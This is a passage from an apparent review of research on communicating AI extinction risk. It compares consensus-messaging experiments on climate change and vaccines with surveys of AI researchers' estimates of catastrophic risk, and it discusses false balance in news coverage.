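Participants in all these experiments gave their final answers soon after the warning. The Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it didn't follow up with its own participants. YouGov found concern about AI ending humanity no higher six months after the 2023 statement than before it. This could be because the warnings' effects wore off or because few people heard them.

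There is just as little evidence on behavior. The Observatory's viewers said they were more likely to vote in a referendum on pausing AI, by 0.1 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10 depending on the item, but they had no such referendum to vote in. Hoes and Gilardi list signing a petition among the outcomes they measured, but their article gives no result for it. Extinction may not be the best subject for advocates who want people to act, since it was the weakest theme when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people.

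None of these studies isolated the effect of hearing the other side, either. People who hear an extinction warning in ordinary life soon hear a scientist call it nonsense, but most participants read or watched only the warning. Everyone in the Harvard audience heard counterarguments, so we can't tell what effect the talk would have had without them. Researchers could find out by giving everyone the same warning and adding a rebuttal for a randomly chosen half. YouGov made a comparison of this kind in 2023 when it asked about a six-month pause, and including the critics' reply barely changed support. But that question measured support for a policy, not belief in the danger.

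## Perceived scientific consensus

The AI experiments described so far gave people headlines, essays, film clips or a live talk about the danger. Climate researchers have concentrated on a much shorter message, which gives the actual share of relevant experts who agree on a claim. An example of such a consensus message is "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening." Perceived consensus is the share of those experts a person thinks agree.

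The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is close to a consensus message. A 2022 meta-analysis of experiments on such messages included texts that only mentioned a large number of scientists in agreement, such as "a recent report produced by 300 expert scientists." The AI statement had more than 350 signers, but a list of names doesn't show what share of the field agrees.

### The gateway belief model

The main theory of how these messages work is the gateway belief model, which *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed and tested. According to the model, a consensus message first raises perceived consensus. People then become surer that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and they worry about it more, which makes them more willing to support public action. Perceived consensus is called the "gateway"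 because the other changes happen only after it changes.

Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, might guess that two-thirds of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming, the average guess in the 2015 study. If she then reads that the figure is 97%, she may raise her guess to 80%, feel slightly surer that humans are responsible, worry slightly more, and say that people should be doing a little more about it.

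Telling laypeople how many climate scientists agree can persuade them because they cannot check the data themselves and can usually rely on two rules of thumb: experts tend to know their subject, and a view that most of them share is probably right. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) adds that people find it easier to change their minds about what scientists think than about their own politics.

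Changes should get smaller along the chain, because only part of each one carries over to the next. In the 2015 study, which measured everything on scales from 0 to 100, the messages raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points. Each of those points was associated with a rise of 0.12 points in the belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 points in the belief that humans are causing it, which comes to 1.5 and 1.9 points. Worry rose by about 1.3 points, partly because of the higher perceived consensus and partly because of the stronger beliefs. Multiplying through the rest of the model gives a rise of about half a point in support for public action.

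The model grew out of surveys in which people who perceived more agreement among scientists also accepted more of the science. In a 2013 experiment by Lewandowsky, Gignac and Vaughan, telling people about the consensus made them more likely to accept human-caused warming. The message also seemed to cancel out the effect of free-market ideology, which is normally associated with doubt about climate change. The true effect of the message may be smaller, though, because the researchers dropped participants who failed a check on the message after reading it, which can leave one group more attentive than the other.

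### How researchers counted to 97%

The best-known source of the 97% figure is *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013), which found 11,944 peer-reviewed papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate skeptics, rated what each abstract implied about the cause of the warming.

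| What the abstract implied | Share of all abstracts |
|---|---|
| No position on the cause | 66.4% |
| Humans are causing global warming | 32.6% |
| Humans are not causing it | 0.7% |
| The cause is uncertain | 0.3% |

The 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that expressed a position (32.6% of all abstracts endorsed the consensus, and 33.6% expressed a position). The calculation excludes the other two-thirds, but a neutral abstract doesn't necessarily mean the scientist doubts the consensus. A biologist writing about the effect of warmer water on fish, for example, has little reason to say in the abstract what is warming it. Cook and colleagues also asked the scientists to rate their own papers. Fewer of those papers were neutral, and 97.2% of the ones with a position endorsed the consensus.

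The economist Richard Tol disputed Cook's method in a re-analysis (Tol (2014), *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*), though he said he had "very little reason to doubt" that the consensus was correct. Two other teams also reached 97%. Doran and Zimmermann surveyed Earth scientists in 2009 and looked at those who actively published on climate, and Anderegg and colleagues analyzed climate scientists' public statements. These studies support the wording "97% of climate scientists" better than Cook's does because they counted scientists rather than papers.

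### The first test and Kahan's objection

In the 2015 study, van der Linden's team recruited 1,104 Americans online, with quotas to resemble the national population. They tested ten versions of the 97% message, including plain text, a pie chart and metaphors, then combined the 989 people who had seen one into a single group. The control group had only 115 people. Everyone answered the same questions at the beginning and end of the survey.

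Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people's values affect their beliefs about science, obtained the data and compared people who had read the message with people who had not, which the article had not done. In Kahan (2017), *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, he found that the two groups ended up with much the same beliefs about climate change and much the same support for public action. Kahan explained on the Cultural Cognition Project website that he had at first misread the article's table of answers before and after the message. For every question except the one about scientists' agreement, the table combined the two groups' answers.

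Kahan also objected to the statistics. The researchers had used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third, such as how much of the message's effect on worry comes from changing readers' estimate of the consensus. In his view, their model linked reading the message only to perceived consensus, so the later links would show only that people who changed one answer tended to change others.

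Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that an effect can pass through an intermediate step without producing a detectable overall difference, because the effects at the end of the chain are small and modest samples miss them. They also said Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, not only their final answers. On that comparison, readers of the message changed significantly more than the control group on human causation and worry. The differences in support for public action and belief that climate change is happening were in the predicted direction but not significant at the usual threshold.

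Kahan was right that the 2015 experiment was poor evidence of an effect on policy support, because its control group of 115 was much too small to detect a difference of half a point on a 100-point scale. A larger experiment was needed, and van der Linden's team had already run one.

### The replication

The replication used 6,301 Americans, split almost evenly between a message group and a control group. The researchers hid its purpose by mixing the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. They told participants to expect a statement picked at random from a large database of media statements, but everyone in the message group saw the 97% sentence. The control group sorted words instead. Both groups then answered a few questions about a new *Star Wars* film before giving their views on climate change again.

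The message group raised its average estimate of the consensus by 16.8 points, and the control group by 0.6. The message group also moved further than the control group on every later question, including support for public action, but these differences were much smaller. On a seven-point scale, belief that humans are causing global warming rose by 0.27 in the message group and 0.07 in the control group. This time all the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce.

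Worry rose by 0.28 points in the message group and by 0.18 in the control group, which had read nothing about the climate. Almost two-thirds of the rise would therefore have happened without the message, perhaps because answering questions about global warming makes people think about it. The Existential Risk Observatory's tests of AI videos had no control group, so they could not have detected a rise like this.

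The replication established that a consensus message changes beliefs and policy support a little. It is weaker evidence that the message does this by changing perceived consensus. The researchers randomly assigned who read the message, but they couldn't randomly assign who would change their estimate of the consensus or become more worried. Someone who read the message attentively, or wanted to please the researchers, might have changed several answers together. Van der Linden and his colleagues correctly argue that looking at changes within a randomized experiment justifies stronger causal conclusions than an ordinary survey does, but it doesn't rule out this possibility.

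Kerr and Wilson tested the order of events differently, surveying 356 college students in New Zealand more than once. They used a cross-lagged panel analysis, which shows whether a person's answer to one question predicts their later answer to another, after accounting for their initial answers to both. If perceived consensus is a gateway, students who think scientists agree should later become surer that climate change is real. Kerr and Wilson found no such pattern. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018), in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs*, replied that Kerr and Wilson had mischaracterized the model, and presented contrary evidence. The disagreement is hard to settle with a sample of this size, especially if few students changed their minds between surveys. The order of events matters less to campaigners than to psychologists, since the message has the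 same effect on support either way.

### How the effect shrinks

Psychologists compare results from different scales by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by how much individuals vary. The result is the effect size, which researchers write as *d* or, with a small correction, *g*. An effect of 0 means the message did not change the average score. The average reader of the message scores higher than about 71% of the control group when the effect is 0.55, and higher than about 55% when it is 0.12.

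Those two figures come from the 2022 meta-analysis, which pooled 43 randomized experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, with more than 30,000 participants. The table shows its results beside those of the American replication and a later experiment in 27 countries.

| Outcome | Van der Linden and colleagues, 2019: U.S. | Meta-analysis, 2022: 43 experiments | Većkalov and colleagues, 2024: 27 countries |
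|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.12 (all factual beliefs) | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 0.23 | 0.12 (all factual beliefs) | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | not measured | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | not measured | 0.02 |

In the meta-analysis, a single message changed what people thought scientists believed more than four times as much as it changed their own beliefs. The effect on perceived consensus varied widely between experiments, while the effect on belief hardly varied. The researchers expected a new experiment to find an effect on belief between 0.04 and 0.20. The results for genetically modified food were close to those for climate change, so the pattern is not limited to one topic. Only two experiments dealt with vaccines.

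Even these figures may be a little high. The effect was 0.36 on perceived consensus and 0.08 on belief in the experiments whose researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. There were only a handful of such experiments, so the difference could be chance. Nearly all the experiments took place online and measured people's answers right after a short message.

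*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 participants that found no convincing effect of communicating the consensus on support for public action. Participants joined through social media, and 68% had a university degree. On average, they already estimated the consensus at about 85%, so they had less to learn from the message than most people would.

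A third of these participants read a longer message, which added that 88% of climate experts agree that climate change is a crisis. This raised readers' estimates of how many experts agree, but it did not make them any more likely to call climate change a crisis, worry or support action than the 97% message alone. This may be because people had already guessed about 84%, or because 88% sounds less decisive than 97%, since it suggests that one expert in eight doesn't agree. The result is important for AI because an extinction warning, like "climate change is a crisis", is a judgment about how bad things are, while "humans are causing climate change" is a claim about cause.

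Telling conservatives that scientists agree on climate change doesn't seem to make them more doubtful of it. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that the message backfires, though they accepted that some conservatives may resent being told what scientists think.

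### Doctors and the COVID-19 vaccine

Almost all of this research measures only what people say in surveys. The strongest evidence that a consensus message can change behavior comes from *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022), which followed the same people in the Czech Republic for nine months.

The study began with a short survey of doctors, sent out in February 2021 by the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or planned to be. Only 24% of the doctors who received the survey replied, so vaccine supporters might have been overrepresented, but 88% of Czech doctors did later get vaccinated.

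The public had a very different impression. In a sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%. Bartoš and his colleagues suspect that news reports helped cause this misperception by giving equal time to enthusiastic and skeptical experts.

On 15 March 2021, when few Czechs could yet get a vaccine, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of this sample three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of doctors' trust and intentions were 5 to 6 points higher than the control group's. From July, when every adult could get a vaccine, the vaccinated share of this group was about 4 points higher than that of the control group, and a gap remained until the study ended in November. Between 70% and 75% of the control group were vaccinated in those months, so the charts persuaded about one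 in seven of the people who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.

Participants might have claimed to be vaccinated to please the researchers, so a different survey company asked them again, and the researchers checked official vaccination certificates. The difference remained in both checks. It was concentrated among people who had not planned to get vaccinated and people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines, as one would expect if the information caused it.

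A rise from 72% to 76% is an effect size of about 0.12, the same as the meta-analysis found for belief. The effect on policy support in the climate experiments was much smaller. Vaccination may be different because a person can do it alone, and because the charts showed what doctors were doing for themselves. A person who learns that 90% of doctors are taking a vaccine knows what to do, but can't work out which climate policy to support from the fact that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change.

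Other vaccine studies have had mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) found that a consensus message improved attitudes to vaccination, but its online sample was small and did not represent the public. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, based on studies another team ran in December 2021, found that people who perceived more agreement among experts were much more favorable to vaccination, but found no sign that raising perceived consensus made anyone more favorable. Vaccines had been free and widely available in many countries for months by then, so the people who remained unvaccinated may have been harder to persuade than the undecided Czechs studied in March.

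### Whether near-unanimity looks like a conspiracy

All of these experiments assume that people treat agreement as a sign of truth. But a skeptic could think that 97% of experts agree because they are all under the same pressure. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans.

Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, they rated the likelihood of human-caused climate change from 0 to 100. They also rated the scientists' skill (the ability to find out the truth) and bias (a tendency to give the same answer whatever the evidence).

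In the group that got no other information, each additional percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by an average of 0.24 points, or about 11 points between 50% and 97% agreement. Higher agreement also made mainstream scientists look both more skilled and more biased, though on average the favorable impression seems to have had more effect. Participants whose opinion of the scientists' skill went up were the most likely to become surer about climate change. Changes in opinion about the scientists explained more of the differences between participants than background traits such as age, education and party did.

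When the imagined agreement among scientists rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. This is weak evidence that most people find 99% suspicious. Two points of extra agreement should raise belief by only about half a point, and people can't place a slider that precisely. If they had answered almost at random around their previous rating, close to half would have lowered it. A better measure of resistance is the 26% of participants who became less convinced overall as agreement increased. Some of these declines may also be noise, but the group may include people who see agreement as collusion.

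Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science. It raised belief by about 2.4 points more than the figures alone had, apparently because it made mainstream scientists look more skilled than dissenting ones. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) tested a similar approach with more than 1,500 Americans who held mistaken beliefs, teaching them why consensus is informative before showing them an article about a scientific consensus. This corrected more false beliefs about genetically engineered food than the article alone did, but it may not have helped with climate change.

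A weakness of the design is that participants saw all five levels in one sitting, so they could tell that the researchers were interested in how the number affected them. In ordinary life, people hear one figure and have nothing to compare it with.

### A prediction for AI

A truthful consensus message about AI would report the share of surveyed AI researchers who agreed with one clearly worded claim, such as that AI could cause human extinction. Because AI researchers are divided on extinction, that share would be well below the 97% reported in climate messages. The 2022 meta-analysis only included numerical messages that reported at least 82% agreement, so predicting the effect of an AI message requires extrapolating from the climate results to lower figures.

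The size of the effect should depend on how far the public's estimate is from the survey figure. Americans in the 2019 replication underestimated the climate consensus by about 30 percentage points, and the message closed a little over half of that gap within minutes. The Czechs underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines by 28 points, and the charts had closed about a fifth of that gap two weeks later.

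Suppose a survey of AI researchers gives a figure 30 points above the public's average guess, and experimenters show that figure to a randomly chosen half of a large sample. The table gives the expected difference between the two halves immediately afterward. The last three rows convert the effect sizes from the climate experiments into percentage points, for a question on which opinion is about evenly split.

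| Outcome | Predicted difference | Result that would contradict the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess of how many AI researchers agree | 10 to 20 points higher | Less than 5 points |
| Share who believe AI could cause extinction | 2 to 6 points higher | More than 10 points |
| Share who are worried about it | 2 to 4 points higher | More than 10 points |
| Share who support a particular policy | 0 to 4 points higher | A larger rise than in belief |

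By the same reasoning, if the survey figure is lower than the public's guess, the message would slightly reduce belief and worry. Campaigners should therefore find out what people think AI researchers believe before using a consensus message.

The true effects may well fall outside these ranges. People's opinions about AI are less settled than their opinions about climate change, and Većkalov and colleagues found that the message worked better on people who had not heard it before, so beliefs about AI might move further. On the other hand, a figure of 50% or 60% might convince readers that the experts don't know, and the 88% message about a climate crisis added nothing even though 88% is a large majority.

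To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in belief, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each half of the experiment.

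## What AI researchers agree and disagree about

Surveys of AI researchers have produced headline figures of 3%, 5%, "half" and 77%, because their questions and respondents differed. No single figure for AI corresponds to the 97% used in climate messages.

### What the surveys asked

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and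 physical work.

Neither number estimates the chance of extinction, which should be lower because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and spare everyone else. But the question also leaves out futures in which people survive and permanently lose control. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, so a message that attributed its answers to "AI researchers" would be inaccurate.

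The largest survey to ask AI researchers directly about extinction dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI outlets and offered them $50 each to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people (15%) did so. Each answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 5% for the plain version, 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause.

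That last result is odd, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version and many chose round numbers, so chance may explain the gap. But YouGov's respondents made the same kind of error about nuclear weapons, and experts may be prone to it too. Researchers' answers also varied widely. On the plain version, Kestin and Soares give a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

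For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London sent emails in June and July 2024 to 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. They offered no payment and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand and found that 3.4% concerned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

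For a much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) got answers from 111 of the 1,090 people he emailed, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Field also emailed fellows of an AI safety program, and about 9% of his sample were safety researchers, which probably raised the 77% a little.

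| Survey | Date | Response | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Standing panel | Chance by 2100 of AI killing over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 7.6% | One greatest worry about AI | 3.4% existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 15% | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10% |
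| Field | Published 2025 | 10% | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |

The surveys' response rates differ more than they appear to, because the UCL survey's 7.6% includes everyone who started it. Only about 5% of the people invited finished, while 14% reached the last question in the AI Impacts survey.

The Pew Research Center has also surveyed 1,013 AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues report that these experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but that both groups wanted more regulation. The survey is useful evidence on policy, but its general questions about AI's effects on society don't measure experts' views on extinction. Other surveys recruit people because they work on AI risk. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, include staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.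 Their judgments may be better informed than those of a typical AI researcher, but such a sample doesn't represent AI researchers as a whole.

### How 3% and "half" can both be true

O'Donovan and colleagues argue from their 3% figure that researchers mostly think of AI as a "normal technology" and that public debate exaggerates how much researchers fear catastrophe. Yet about half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more.

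The AI Impacts and UCL surveys can both be right. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will one day kill or permanently disempower humanity, and also thinks that AI-generated lies will almost certainly damage elections within a few years. She would fall in the worried half of the AI Impacts survey. The UCL survey asked for a single worry, so her answer there would be misinformation.

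The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. When 1,345 respondents rated eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the most of any harm. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe came seventh. But each of the eleven harms deserved at least substantial concern according to more than 30% of respondents. A risk can therefore worry a third of researchers even if very few of them consider it the top one. Similarly, more members of the public agree that AI is a risk when a pollster asks about it than name it unprompted.

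The 3% also depends on how the UCL team divided its categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding them all together gives 12%, but this is an upper limit because coders could put one answer in up to three categories, and some of these answers may not have been about catastrophe. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who says she did most of the coding, agrees that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story," but considers such fears a small part of what worries researchers.

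It is false that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction. It is also false that half of them think AI will wipe us out, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts questions

Some researchers think the AI Impacts survey's questions led to its alarming results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," and that some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task.

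He was right about the assumption, but it matters less than he suggested. The assumption appears in a question that everyone answered, about how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. The three extinction questions do not include the assumption, and their medians were the same or higher. Respondents might still have had it in mind, since they answered the extinction questions later.

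Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that its questions didn't describe how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should do so.

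Van Erven's criticism has some merit, because people who give the same number may be imagining very different events. Grace concedes part of this in *FAQ*, a longer reply to critics. Her question combines extinction with severe disempowerment, some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those other outcomes. Most of the headlines shortened the results to "risk of extinction", which she warns can mislead.

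O'Donovan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace and her colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. They also mention a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell almost a millionfold when the experimenters gave them examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages. Grace doubts that her respondents overstated the risk in this way, because someone who means one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also defends the survey as a test of the common claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and it does refute that claim. But a consensus message persuades people because they assume the experts know more than they do, and AI researchers' advantage over the public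 is much clearer on how AI systems work than on what will happen this century.

The results may also be skewed by who declined to answer. Critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who also support campaigns about existential risk, and that worried researchers might have been keener to respond. Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress." Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people keen on the subject can't account for that figure. Skeptics who declined, like Dietterich, could still have affected the results. A tiny informal poll suggested that people who avoided the survey because of their opinions might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks that figure is unlikely. Even if it were right, and all of them would have put the chance of an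 extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall only from 58% to about 53%, provided that the other non-respondents were like the people who answered. About one non-respondent in six would have to be such a skeptic to bring the share down to half. The median therefore looks fairly reliable, but the 58% is only approximate.

### Three messages and the evidence for them

A campaigner could use these surveys honestly in a message about how likely researchers think extinction is, what they want society to do, or how uncertain they are.

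The message about probability might be "In 2023, about half of surveyed AI researchers saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment." The AI Impacts data support this statement as long as it keeps the date, the word "surveyed" and the mention of disempowerment. "At least a 10% chance" would be harder to defend because the share of researchers who gave that answer ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the version of the question.

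This message could easily backfire. In the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, three times the researchers' median for a broader outcome. Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, thinks AI probably could wipe out humanity, and she might be relieved to hear that experts say 5%. Someone who gave it a 1% chance, the most common answer in that poll, would find the same message alarming. Readers may also mix up the message's two percentages.

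The percentage of researchers who agree would be easier to understand, but the closest available figure is low. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 people answered the survey, which took place before ChatGPT was released, and readers of a message based on this result would conclude that most experts disagreed.

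The message with the best survey support is "Seven in ten surveyed AI researchers think society should give AI safety research more priority." In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered the question thought so, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Field's 77% also supports this. But the survey defined safety research as work mainly intended to reduce any risk from AI, and for half of the respondents, the examples included bias. A researcher who worries only about unfair hiring software could have answered "more." So the message accurately reports what researchers want, but it isn't evidence that they fear extinction.

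When AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Those views may have changed since, but the 70% figure also isn't evidence that researchers want to slow AI down, and a campaigner who used it to support a pause would be misleading people.

The third message would be that experts are unsure: "Most surveyed AI researchers think that AI able to outperform humans at everything could turn out extremely well or extremely badly for humanity." In the AI Impacts survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw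 both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from individual researchers' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them, across questions on many subjects besides risk. The message about uncertainty therefore has good support, though it must mention the kind of AI that respondents were told to assume. However, "could go either way" gives readers little reason to change their minds. None of the three messages reaches 82% agreement, the lowest figure in the 2022 meta-analysis.

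All three messages also rely on answers from 2023, and opinions may have shifted. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote her reply to critics in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the LEAP panel's forecasts from spring 2026 with those the same people had made nine months earlier. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so experts who expect a more powerful technology are not necessarily more pessimistic about it.

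### Two experiments on "socially good AI"

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook have applied the gateway belief model to the benefits of AI rather than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people read about scientists' agreement on AI that serves society. The messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through those changes, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it.

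The results suggest that perceived consensus matters for AI as well as for climate change, but they leave open whether the same is true of extinction warnings. The reported effects are indirect, operating through perceived consensus, and as in the 2015 climate experiment, they could exist without a detectable overall difference in support. The messages were also good news. Supporting research into useful AI requires almost no sacrifice from readers, whereas someone persuaded by an extinction warning may have to accept slower progress, higher prices or new regulation. Finally, the effect came through hope, while a warning would work, if at all, through worry.

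In the experiments, the effect also depended on whether readers thought scientists could work together effectively. It came more through hope among readers who thought so, and more through beliefs among those who doubted it. An extinction warning may lower that confidence, since it comes from people who work for rival companies and are asking governments to help them slow down together. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen group that seven in ten AI researchers want more safety research, then measuring the effect on worry, policy support and faith in scientists.

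## Visible disagreement among experts

Few people ever see a survey of AI researchers. They are more likely to see one famous scientist on the news warning that AI could kill everyone, and another calling the idea science fiction. Visible dissent is expert disagreement that an audience can see, whether or not it reflects the balance of expert opinion. If people's beliefs depend on how much experts seem to agree, visible dissent should weaken an extinction warning. Research on climate change and vaccines mostly supports this, but it suggests that dissent can frighten people as well as reassure them.

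### Manufactured doubt, minority views and divided fields

Some dissent is manufactured doubt, organized to make a settled question look open. The organizers of the 1995 Leipzig Declaration presented it as a refutation of the climate consensus, but according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many of its 105 signers worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) describes a plan, leaked in 1998, by people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. They wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations, and measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

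Other dissenters are sincere but few. In a University of Chicago poll of a panel of leading economists, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, while 2% disagreed. The same panel is divided on other questions. For example, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain.

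False balance is coverage that gives two sides equal space when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly split. For example, quoting one economist from each side creates false balance on the carbon tax, where economists largely agree, but not on the minimum wage, where they are more evenly divided.

AI experts are divided over the danger of extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about half the researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or higher. Field found that his 111 experts fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Neither view is fringe. But most researchers in the 2023 survey wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, so outright opposition to prioritizing it more is a minority view. A reporter could therefore treat the danger as an open question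 and still create false balance by presenting experts as evenly split on whether to do more safety research.

Companies with money at stake could manufacture doubt about the dangers of AI as well. But the best-known dissenter, Yann LeCun, is a leading scientist in the field and has rejected the warnings for years.

### Balance in the news

Boykoff and Boykoff measured how often American newspapers treated the human role in global warming as unsettled. They sampled about one in six news stories that mentioned global warming in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with the cause, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but made clear that humans were contributing,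 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and 6% mentioned only the human contribution.

Most news stories about climate change in 1988 and 1989 emphasized the human contribution. Equal treatment of both sides became the norm in 1990, although the scientific evidence had not weakened. By then the issue was becoming political, and a small group of skeptics had begun to appear regularly in the news.

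The study's second result is less convincing. Boykoff and Boykoff found that 78% of stories were balanced about what to do. They called this biased too, because they took the scientific position to be that governments should impose mandatory cuts immediately. A writer at the blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a problem but objected that the study had confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection is fair, because although scientists can establish what is warming the planet, the choice between mandatory and voluntary cuts also depends on what people are willing to pay.

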